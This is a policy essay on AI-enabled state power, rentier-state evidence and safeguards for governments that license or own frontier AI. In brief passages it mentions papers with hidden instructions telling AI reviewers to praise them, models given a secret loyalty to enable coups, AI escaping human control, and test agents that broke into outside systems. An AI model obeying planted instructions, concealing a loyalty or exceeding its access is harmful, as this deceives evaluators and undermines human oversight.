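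Most budgets have to serve several goals at once. Suppose $1 million spent on a rural clinic would give patients 12 more years of healthy life, and the same amount spent on a city bus route would save passengers 70,000 hours. If the government values a healthy year at $100,000 and an hour at $15, the clinic is worth $1.2 million and the bus route $1.05 million. If it values an hour at $20, the bus route is worth $1.4 million, more than the clinic. Even with a perfect forecast of both projects, the government couldn't tell which value is right. Lobbyists for bus companies would switch from arguing about particular routes to arguing about the value of an hour, since a single change could help the companies in every city.

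American climate policy provides a precedent. Economists estimate the social cost of carbon, the harm in dollars from one more tonne of carbon dioxide, and agencies use it to decide whether a rule is worth its cost. The first Trump administration used figures of roughly $1 to $7. The Biden administration raised the figure to $51, and its environmental agency adopted $190 in 2023. New research explains part of the difference, but most of the rest came from choices about whether to count harm outside the United States and how much weight to give harm in the distant future. A rule that cost $100 for each tonne it prevented would be judged worth its cost at $190 but not at $51.

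AI would shift much of the lobbying towards whoever set its goals, though it could still reduce waste. Officials with a good model would rely less on an industry's own estimates of project costs. If the government published the values it used, opponents could at least argue about them openly. Congress would still have to pass the budget, and its members would want spending in their districts.

Applicants would also learn to write proposals that appeal to AI reviewers. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise them. A funding agency could filter out such crude tricks, but it would have more trouble with an applicant who had early access to a stronger model and used it to test a thousand versions of a proposal.

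## Would a government with its own frontier AI still need anyone's support?

Interest groups have leverage largely because a government needs things from other people. It can't collect much tax unless they earn money, and it can't run hospitals, prisons or an army without staff. Several writers on AI argue that a government with capable enough AI could do without many of these people, who would then lose much of their influence. The argument goes like this:

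1. Rulers need money, workers, soldiers, officials and expert advice.
2. The people who supply these things can hold them back, so rulers offer something in return, such as a vote, fair courts or schools.
3. AI could do much of the work, and a government that owned or taxed AI companies could raise money without relying on most people's wages.
4. People whom a government doesn't need have nothing to withhold, so it can more easily take back what earlier generations won.

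History offers some evidence about the bargaining, but the claims about AI are forecasts.

### Taxes, soldiers and parliaments

Medieval kings in Western Europe often summoned parliaments because they needed money, usually for war. Bates and Lien's *A note on taxation, development, and representative government* (1985) uses this history to model a government that bargains with its taxpayers. In the model, the government can let taxpayers influence policy so that they pay more willingly, and those who can most easily move their wealth get the best terms.

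Suppose a country's mining and software industries each make $100 billion in profit, and the government raises its tax on profits from 30% to 40%. The mines can't move, so they pay $40 billion instead of $30 billion. If the software companies shift 30% of their business abroad, they pay $28 billion, which is less than before. To get more from them, the government has to offer them something.

Data centres are like mines in that a company can choose where to build one but can't easily move it afterwards. A government that relied on taxes from existing data centres would therefore have less need to bargain than one that relied on taxes from skilled workers, who can emigrate.

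*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) cites the sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that states became more responsive to their citizens because they relied on them for labour, taxes and military service. A state that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights.

Soldiers can also hesitate to carry out orders. On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Within hours, enough lawmakers got inside to vote against the decree. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it partly credited citizens who had resisted and soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

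But rulers have also depended on people without giving them any rights. Being useful to a ruler helps only those who can refuse to cooperate. Russian serfs grew much of the country's food and filled its armies, yet had almost no say in government.

### What happened when governments captured the oil money

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from a resource such as oil, rather than from taxing its people. An autocrat with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, so fewer people may demand a say in government. Ross (2015) reviewed this research and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer.

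Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, disagreed. Comparing countries with and without oil can mislead, because they may also differ in other ways that affect democracy, so Haber and Menaldo followed each country over time, using data from as far back as 1800. They found no link between growing reliance on resources and authoritarian rule, and in many of their tests, greater reliance was linked to more democracy.

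Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was partly right. Until the 1970s, a few international companies took most of the profits from oil outside the West. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept new terms. One study that Andersen and Ross cite found that expropriation raised governments' share of oil profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

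The effect on democracy appeared soon afterwards. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with significant oil production became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. Haber and Menaldo correctly observed that many oil countries were becoming more democratic, but after 1980 the other countries became democracies more than twice as often.

This is some of the best evidence that state ownership matters, because several of these countries had produced oil for decades before the money began going to different recipients. However, Andersen and Ross say they can't prove that nationalisation was the cause, because the data on it are too unreliable. Oil prices also soared in the 1970s, which would have made governments richer anyway. The estimated effect depends heavily on when it is assumed to have begun. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by one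 point out of 100 over five years if the effect began in 1980, but by 4.7 points if it began in 1984.

The evidence is much weaker for countries that were already democracies. Other studies cited by Andersen and Ross find that oil has no average effect on them. Ahmadov's *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (2013) combined earlier studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy overall, but the link varied considerably with a country's region and institutions. In Guyana, which began producing oil in 2019, Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels* found that the new wealth had not transformed politics in the way the theory predicts. An American government that grew rich from AI would start with long-established courts and regular elections, so Norway is probably a better guide to its future than Saudi Arabia, unless AI also weakened those institutions.

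### Could AI be worse than oil?

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that a government could do without its citizens' support. Governments invest in education, roads and courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax. Companies offer good pay because they need staff. If AI could do most jobs better and more cheaply, neither would get much return from investing in people. Parents might still want human teachers, but the government would have less reason to pay for schools.

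Rulers of oil states still need people to run the army and the civil service, and they have a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. Drago and Laine think AI would remove both, because it could eventually replace those people and wouldn't run out.

An autocrat who doesn't need people's work may still fear a revolt. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, quoted by Drago and Laine, compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. Oman expanded its public services rapidly and cut child mortality from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to nine in 2010. Equatorial Guinea left most of its people in extreme poverty. Eibl and Hertog argue that a credible threat of revolt leads rulers to buy off the population with generous spending like Oman's. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would protect people from a ruler with advanced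 AI, because surveillance and cheap drones could stop a revolt before it spread.

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence without anyone planning it. A ministry might use AI to draft laws because it is faster, and a police force might use it to predict unrest because that seems safer. Each decision could be sensible, but together they would mean the government needed fewer people's cooperation. Politicians could lose control too if they relied on AI to tell them what to pass, how to word it and what the existing law meant. They would still formally make the decisions but might not understand them.

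Taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would replace lost wages but could make the political problem worse. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people would then depend on the government for money while the government no longer depended on them. Senator Sanders's proposed dividend of about $1,000 a year is too small to have this effect. But if a family got most of its income from such a payment, officials could threaten opponents by delaying or reducing it. This would be harder if the law fixed an equal payment for everyone.

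### Fewer people to refuse an order

Yoon failed partly because he needed soldiers to act quickly and they didn't. In the April 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a small group seize power with far fewer helpers. They describe three main dangers. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could secretly build such loyalty into a model that others use. A small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to outmanoeuvre everyone else.

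Armed forces still consist mostly of people, so this is a warning about future systems. But the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security work already raises a related problem. Commanders need equipment that works, yet a model that carried out every order would remove the check that reluctant soldiers provided in Seoul.

### One project or several?

A government that controlled the only frontier project would have less need to persuade outsiders than one that bought AI from competing companies. Hadshar and Davidson compared the two arrangements in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024). They considered whether Western countries should combine their efforts to build artificial general intelligence, as in the national project Aschenbrenner forecast.

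Supporters of a single project hope it would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety. A company that fears a rival may release a model before testing it properly, and a single project would have no Western rival. But teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies from cutting corners. Competition can also improve safety, since companies have reason to look for flaws in one another's models and some customers prefer a safer product.

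A single project could also pool computing power and get further ahead of China, which would give it more time for testing. Suppose competing American companies would take 12 months to reach a certain level of AI and China would take 15. If pooling cut the American time to eight months, the lead would grow from three months to seven, and the project could pause for half a year and still be ahead. But if China responded with a national project and took 10 months, the lead would shrink to two. Forethought thinks China probably would speed up. Bureaucracy might also slow the American project, and politicians who had created it to beat China might refuse to let it pause.

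The security argument is similarly uncertain. One project would have fewer systems to defend than several companies and could use the government's best protection. But it would also be a more valuable target, and if it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the companies it replaced. The government could instead require every developer to meet a high security standard. Preventing theft may not delay rivals much if they can build similar models themselves, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's results in cyberattack tests suggest.

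Hadshar and Davidson tentatively reject a single project because it would concentrate too much power. Without competitors, the project would have less reason to sell its best AI to the public. Fewer outside experts would be able to detect wrongdoing or a hidden loyalty, and the project would probably work more closely with the president. Rules could require it to share its models, but its leaders might later drop those rules, whereas a company in a competitive market has to keep selling or lose customers.

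Hadshar and Davidson stress that they could easily be wrong. A single project would look better if no other kind could be secured, or if regulators failed to stop companies from racing. Much also depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. They put the chance of such a catastrophe below 10%, lower than many others in the field do. Someone who thought it much higher might accept a greater risk of dictatorship to reduce it. Hadshar and Davidson also expect the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement to matter more than the number of projects.

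The events of 2026 weaken part of their case. Competition lets the public choose between AIs, but it also lets the government choose between suppliers, as the Pentagon could when Anthropic refused its terms. Having several developers therefore does more to protect people's access to AI than to prevent a government from misusing it.

### Who would a government still need?

Keeping AI in private hands wouldn't preserve everyone else's influence. Drago and Laine expect companies to stop needing most workers too, and think automated businesses could increasingly trade with one another instead of selling to consumers. Private owners would still need a government to protect their property, whereas a government with its own AI and army would have no higher authority over it. Voters can, however, remove a government but not a company's board, so whether public or private control is more dangerous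 depends largely on whether elections still work.

The political influence of retired people suggests that votes can protect those who no longer work. Retired people do little paid work and seldom serve in the armed forces, yet Social Security, which goes mostly to them, takes about a fifth of the US federal budget. Politicians of both parties hesitate to cut it because retired people vote in large numbers. If AI put most people in the same position, they too could vote for an income and public services.

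But that protection depends on officials to count the votes, judges to enforce the result and the armed forces to accept it. A president who controlled AI systems that did all three jobs might be able to ignore an election. Automating the courts, the police and the army would therefore threaten voters' influence more than automating the tax office would.

A government would also need suppliers for some time. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can produce. Neither is under American ownership, so an American government couldn't end its dependence on them by nationalising AI developers. Data centres also need electricity, land and people to build and repair them. Drago and Laine accept that owners of land, energy and computing hardware would keep their value, and that people might keep doing manual work until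 robots improved.

This dependence wouldn't help most of the public much. A government that now needs tens of millions of taxpayers might come to rely mainly on a few chip and energy companies and several thousand specialists. These companies and specialists would have more structural power than before, and could organise easily because there are so few of them. They might use it to defend elections and civil liberties, but they could equally use it to get cheap land and lower taxes.

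### Signs that dependence is weakening

Taxes are the easiest thing to measure. Drago and Laine note that corporate taxes averaged 11.5% of government revenue in rich countries in 2022. Oil supplies about 30% of revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and Drago and Laine would take a rise in the corporate tax share towards those levels as a sign that the intelligence curse had begun. In the 2024 financial year, the US government got about 84% of its revenue from individual income and payroll taxes. But income tax includes what shareholders pay on their gains, so that figure could stay high even if most of the money came from people who owned AI companies. A fall in payroll taxes, which depend on wages, would be a clearer warning. So would a fall in the share of national income that goes to workers, which Kulveit and colleagues say has stayed around 60% in the United States for more than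 a century.

Public employment is harder to interpret. The US government cut its civilian workforce by about a tenth in 2025, mainly for political reasons. Its civilian cybersecurity agency may now be too short of staff to test AI models on time, so the government evidently still needed some of the people who left. Its dependence on employees would be weakening if an agency lost a third of its staff and did the same work as well as before.

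The number of strikes is a poor measure of how much a government needs its workers, because they may stay at work either when they are content or when they know a strike would fail. The disruption when they stop work is a better measure. In August 1981 President Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers, and supervisors and military controllers kept much of the traffic moving. In January 2019, during a government shutdown that had left controllers unpaid, the absence of about ten of them at two centres delayed flights across the eastern United States. President Trump, who was already under pressure to reopen the government, agreed to do so the same day. Unlike in 1981, no replacements were ready. If AI could direct aircraft safely, a walkout by all the controllers might cause less disruption than those ten absences did.

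Other changes could be hard to observe. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much governments use AI in policing, the armed forces, the courts and policymaking, but much of the military information would be secret. Researchers could also repeat studies of whether public opinion predicts policy, using the same method every few years. They still disagree about how much influence average citizens have, but a steady fall in the measured influence would be a warning regardless.

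## What rules could keep a controlling government open to many groups?

A government that needs less from its citizens has fewer practical reasons to listen to them, so legal duties to listen matter more. Lawmakers and analysts have proposed several such duties for governments that license or own AI. Hardly any government has tried them on frontier models, so most of the evidence comes from rules on medicines, telephones, electricity and surveillance.

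### Published criteria and reasons

Secret standards let officials favour one company without anyone noticing. A law could make the regulator publish what it measures, the score a model needs to pass and the reasons for each decision. The regulator could still keep the test questions secret so that developers couldn't train models on them.

Requiring officials to publish their standard for approving AI releases would at least force them to have one. In June 2026 Dean Ball suspected that the Trump administration itself didn't know what would satisfy it, and in *What Should Be Done* he predicted that officials would therefore refuse every general release until they had a standard. That was too pessimistic, since they let OpenAI release GPT-5.6 widely within two weeks.

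Companies are also more honest about a regulator's decisions when the regulator publishes its reasons. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) long kept its letters refusing new medicines confidential. In 2015 Peter Lurie and colleagues at the agency compared 61 of these letters with what the companies had told the public. The press releases matched only 14% of the FDA's statements. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, but only one of those companies mentioned this.

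Officials can still decide for political reasons and write respectable ones afterwards. Publication makes this harder mainly when outsiders can compare two similar cases.

### Deadlines and expiry dates

Officials can block a model without formally refusing it if they never finish the review. A deadline can prevent this, but its effect depends on what happens if officials miss it. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, would let the developer release the model in that case. If a missed deadline counted as a refusal instead, officials could still block a model by not acting.

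Deadlines can also make reviewers careless. In 1992, Congress gave the FDA target dates for drug reviews. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that medicines approved just before their deadlines were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed the data. A law could reduce deadline pressure by letting AI testers extend a review once if they publish an explanation.

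An expiry date makes officials justify a power again after the emergency that led to it. In 2001 Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. One of the other two came up for renewal in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress then ended that collection. Expiry dates seem to work best when the public knows how officials have used the power.

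### Courts and Congress

Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the June executive order rests on broad discretion and is meant to bypass accountability to the courts. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to guarantee disclosure and access to the courts whenever officials restrict a model, whatever legal power they use. Officials could otherwise avoid the FRONTIER Act by going back to export controls.

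Judges may still defer to the government if the evidence is secret. The court that approves surveillance of suspected foreign agents normally hears only the government's side, and between 1979 and 2012 it refused about a dozen of nearly 34,000 applications. It approved some others only after changes, so the number of refusals understates its scrutiny. An AI law could let a lawyer with a security clearance examine the evidence and argue for the developer.

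The center also suggests that Congress might be able to override a restriction. But under a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a measure that the president can veto. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House's 248–181 vote to override the veto fell short of two-thirds.

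A law could avoid the veto problem by making each restriction lapse after, say, 60 days unless Congress voted to continue it. The president would then need Congress's support to keep a model off the market. But if Congress deadlocked, the restriction would lapse even if the model was dangerous.

### A commission the president can dismiss

An independent commission is meant to stop a president from using licences to reward friends and punish critics. Congress used to protect commissioners by giving them fixed terms and letting the president dismiss them only for causes such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three, that this protection was unconstitutional for members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law.

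The ruling overturned a precedent from 1935. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar agencies at will. The Court regards an agency as using executive power when it enforces a law against private parties. A federal commission that refused AI licences would almost certainly be using that power. This is less certain for a commission that only voted the public's shares, like the one in Senator Sanders's bill, because the Court declined to define the limits of executive power.

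The main exception is the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. On the same day, the Court let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, stay in office while she fought her dismissal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The Court relied on a long tradition of protecting central banking from politics, which a new AI agency couldn't claim.

Central banks also provide some of the best-known evidence that independence matters. In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation without slower growth. However, countries that dislike inflation more may be more likely to make their central banks independent. The evidence from the FTC is less encouraging. The law firm Weil says the White House had significant influence over the agency even before the ruling, although job protection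 may have given commissioners from the other party a voice.

Congress can still write rules about how a commission decides. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority of votes. Suppose an AI commission had three members from the president's party and two from the other party, and needed four votes to act. The president's three couldn't target a company on their own. If the president dismissed the other two, the commission couldn't act.

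Requiring a minimum number of votes for a licensing commission's decisions would protect a single company from unfair treatment, but it would also let a president disable the commission by leaving it with too few members to act. The Federal Election Commission, which needs four votes from six members, has repeatedly gone for months without enough members to make decisions. The effect of such a shutdown on AI would depend on the licensing law. If every model needed approval, no developer could release one. If developers could release a model unless the commission objected, the commission could not block a dangerous one.

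### Separating the owner from the regulator

A government that owns part of an AI company has a reason to regulate it lightly. Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders, in Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, give the example of a public fund that owns Nvidia shares. If Nvidia's value grew from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the fund's stake would double in value, so its managers would support chip sales as keenly as any private investor. Schneier and Sanders suspect that AI billionaires are open to public stakes because they expect favourable policies in return.

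Good evidence for this worry comes from European telephone companies. Geoff Edwards and Leonard Waverman studied the fees new companies paid to connect to the established company's network in 15 countries between 1997 and 2003. The fees were higher where the government owned more of the established company, which suggests that governments were protecting their investment. This effect was weaker where the regulator was more independent of the government.

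Congress separated nuclear safety from the promotion of nuclear power when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. It could likewise put the government's shares in AI companies in a fund that has no voting rights and may not contact the safety regulator. But since *Slaughter*, the president can probably dismiss the heads of both the fund and the regulator, so separating them offers less protection than it did in 1974.

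### Equal access

An equal-access duty is meant to prevent favouritism in who gets a model early. After the break-up of AT&T's telephone monopoly in 1984, local companies had to give every long-distance carrier the same quality of connection. Over the next ten years AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% to about 55%, though other changes helped its competitors too.

The government could publish the conditions for early access to new AI models and offer the same terms to every applicant who met them. If it gave a model to one political party's national committee, it would have to offer it to the other party's committee too. Broadcasters already have a similar duty to candidates. The public can't see who is using an unreleased model the way it can see who appears on television, so an equal-access rule for AI would need a public register of recipients.

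Officials could still choose conditions that suited their friends. Even a fair condition, such as a round-the-clock security team, would exclude most small hospitals. Each additional recipient also makes a leak more likely.

### A paid advocate for people who don't organise

According to Olson's theory, large groups whose members each have little at stake will often have nobody to argue for them. Most American states try to solve this in electricity cases by paying a public advocate to represent household customers. The advocate can hire accountants, question the electricity company's witnesses and appeal against the state commission's decisions.

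Consumer advocates appear to change what regulators do. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found in 2014 that regulators tended to allow utilities lower returns in states with an advocate. On a $2 billion asset base, cutting the return by a quarter of a percentage point would save customers $5 million a year. Stephen Littlechild, a former British electricity regulator, found that settlements negotiated by Florida's advocate accounted for most of the value of the state's electricity price cuts over several decades. The comparison between states may overstate the effect of advocates, because a state that sets one up may already be tougher on utilities.

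Ohio had an advocate too, but the legislature still gave FirstEnergy its bailout. Legislators had sharply cut the advocate's budget in 2011. An AI advocate funded by a fixed charge on licences would be safer from such cuts. But its job would be harder than representing electricity customers, who nearly all want lower bills. Users of AI may want a quick release, while people who fear cyberattacks want a slow one. A single advocate would have to choose between them, so two might be better.

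### Several developers and a public one

A government that relies on one developer has no alternative if that developer hides a fault or raises its price. The US Air Force had depended on Pratt & Whitney for fighter engines, but in 1984 it began to split its orders between Pratt & Whitney and General Electric, and got better warranties. A second supplier looks wasteful when budgets are tight, though, and in 2011 the Pentagon cancelled an alternative engine for its F-35 fighter to save money. A law could require the government to buy from at least two AI developers and forbid it to reserve most computing power for one.

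Schneier and Sanders prefer to share AI wealth through taxes, for instance on the energy data centres use, and to influence the technology through an "AI Public Option", in which public institutions would build and run models. Private companies would have to match or beat those models to win customers, and the government wouldn't need a stake in the companies.

Their main example is Apertus, an openly published Swiss model released in 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, and its makers trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages. Spain has funded the ALIA family of models for Spanish and the country's other official languages. Singapore's SEA-LION serves South-East Asian languages, but recent versions build on open models from companies such as Google and Alibaba, so it is only partly independent of them.

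Schneier and Sanders accept that Apertus doesn't seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on performance. It can therefore put little pressure on their prices for difficult work. It is more useful as an example of openness, because outsiders can check how its makers trained it and officials can't take back copies that people have already downloaded. A public model without published weights would give users neither protection.

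### Three packages and their authors' interests

OpenAI, the Center for American Progress and Ball combine some of these safeguards in different ways.

| | OpenAI | Center for American Progress | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks developers | Federal testers and private auditors | Congress would decide | Private auditors certified by the government |
| Power to stop a release | None | Temporary | Only if Congress makes certification compulsory |
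| Main limit on officials | A deadline for tests | Disclosure, courts and perhaps Congress | Private auditors do most of the checking |
| State safety laws | Federal law overrides them | No proposal | Congress adopts similar rules nationally |

Under the blueprint, OpenAI would keep the final decision on releasing its own models and would be exempt from state laws on frontier safety. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI: A Markup* warns that the exemption could begin years before the federal tests work, leaving neither state laws nor federal tests in force. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* sensibly proposes leaving state laws alone until the federal system meets minimum conditions. The blueprint would also ban federal agencies from using frontier models that have not been officially tested, which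 would help developers that can easily arrange a test.

OpenAI's plan isn't entirely self-serving, since it includes annual audits and protection for whistleblowers and gives no blanket exemption from liability. The company campaigned harder for binding rules in September, after some of its agents had broken into outside systems during tests. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists "pre-deployment evaluation gates" among the company's requests. Anthropic had already gone further in June with a plan that would let the government block or reverse a release.

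The Center for American Progress is a progressive think tank with close ties to the Democratic Party. Its package would shift power from a Republican president to Congress, which Democrats will control from January 2027. However, the same rules would limit a later Democratic president. The package has the strongest checks on officials but gives little detail on what a model must do to pass.

Ball would regulate the whole company instead of each model, so auditors could also examine AI that a laboratory uses only internally. Certification, voluntary in his 2025 paper, could become compulsory for the largest laboratories. He argues that private auditors could adapt faster than the government and pay experts more. He accepts that at first they would mostly check whether laboratories followed their own safety plans. Americans for Responsible Innovation insists that the government keep the power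 to act when private auditors fail.

Ball disclosed in his essay that he was about to join OpenAI, where he would help to shape its policy on frontier AI, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI would benefit if certified developers were protected from lawsuits. Ball also has ties to Fathom, an organisation that sponsored SB 813, a California law based on a similar idea. The law, which took its final form in September 2026, creates a framework for independent assessments of AI risks. But Ball had published his proposal more than a year before he took the job, and technology trade associations opposed the California bill while AI safety groups supported it, according to a California Assembly analysis.

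None of the three packages includes a paid advocate for the public or a duty to give equal access. These safeguards would do the most for small businesses and unorganised citizens, who had no part in writing any of the plans.

### One refusal, with and without safeguards

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that is good at finding software flaws. Government testers let it attack a simulated hospital network 200 times, and it breaks in three times. A rival's model, already on sale, got the same result.

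Without safeguards, an official phones the developer on day 30 and tells it to wait. The developer doesn't know what test result would be acceptable, or whether the test is the real problem. It hires a former White House aide, stops criticising the administration and offers to let officials choose its first customers. On day 50 the official allows the release. Hospitals never learn that there was a danger, and the rival's model stays on sale. Nobody outside can tell whether the refusal was justified.

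With procedural safeguards, the developer knows from the start that the limit is one break-in per 200 attempts. On day 30 the regulator refuses the model in writing and publishes the score. At a hearing on day 40, the developer asks why its rival can sell an equally dangerous model. The public advocate asks for hospitals of every size to get supervised access so they can repair their systems. On day 60 a judge, who has seen the secret evidence, upholds the limit but orders the regulator to apply it to both companies. The developer improves the model's safeguards, passes a new test and releases the model on day 75.

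The fair procedure takes 25 days longer in this example. The government's restrictions of June 2026 each lasted less than three weeks, so a developer with good connections might well prefer to telephone an official. Smaller companies and hospitals gain more from the formal procedure because they are less likely to have contacts in government.

A model that exceeds the published limit could also pass the test by luck. A model that breaks in once per 100 attempts on average, twice the rate the limit allows, has a 40% chance of passing a single test of 200 attempts. If the developer could take the test twice without changing the model, the chance of passing at least once would be about 65%. The regulator would need longer tests or a cap on retakes, and developers would lobby over both.

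The president could also dismiss the regulator's leaders on day 35 and appoint people who would approve the model. The written refusal and the test score would already be public, so the new leaders would have to explain what had changed. If they had no good explanation, a court could overturn their decision, though only if the law let someone other than the developer sue. The developer would have no reason to challenge an approval, but the public advocate or a hospital might.
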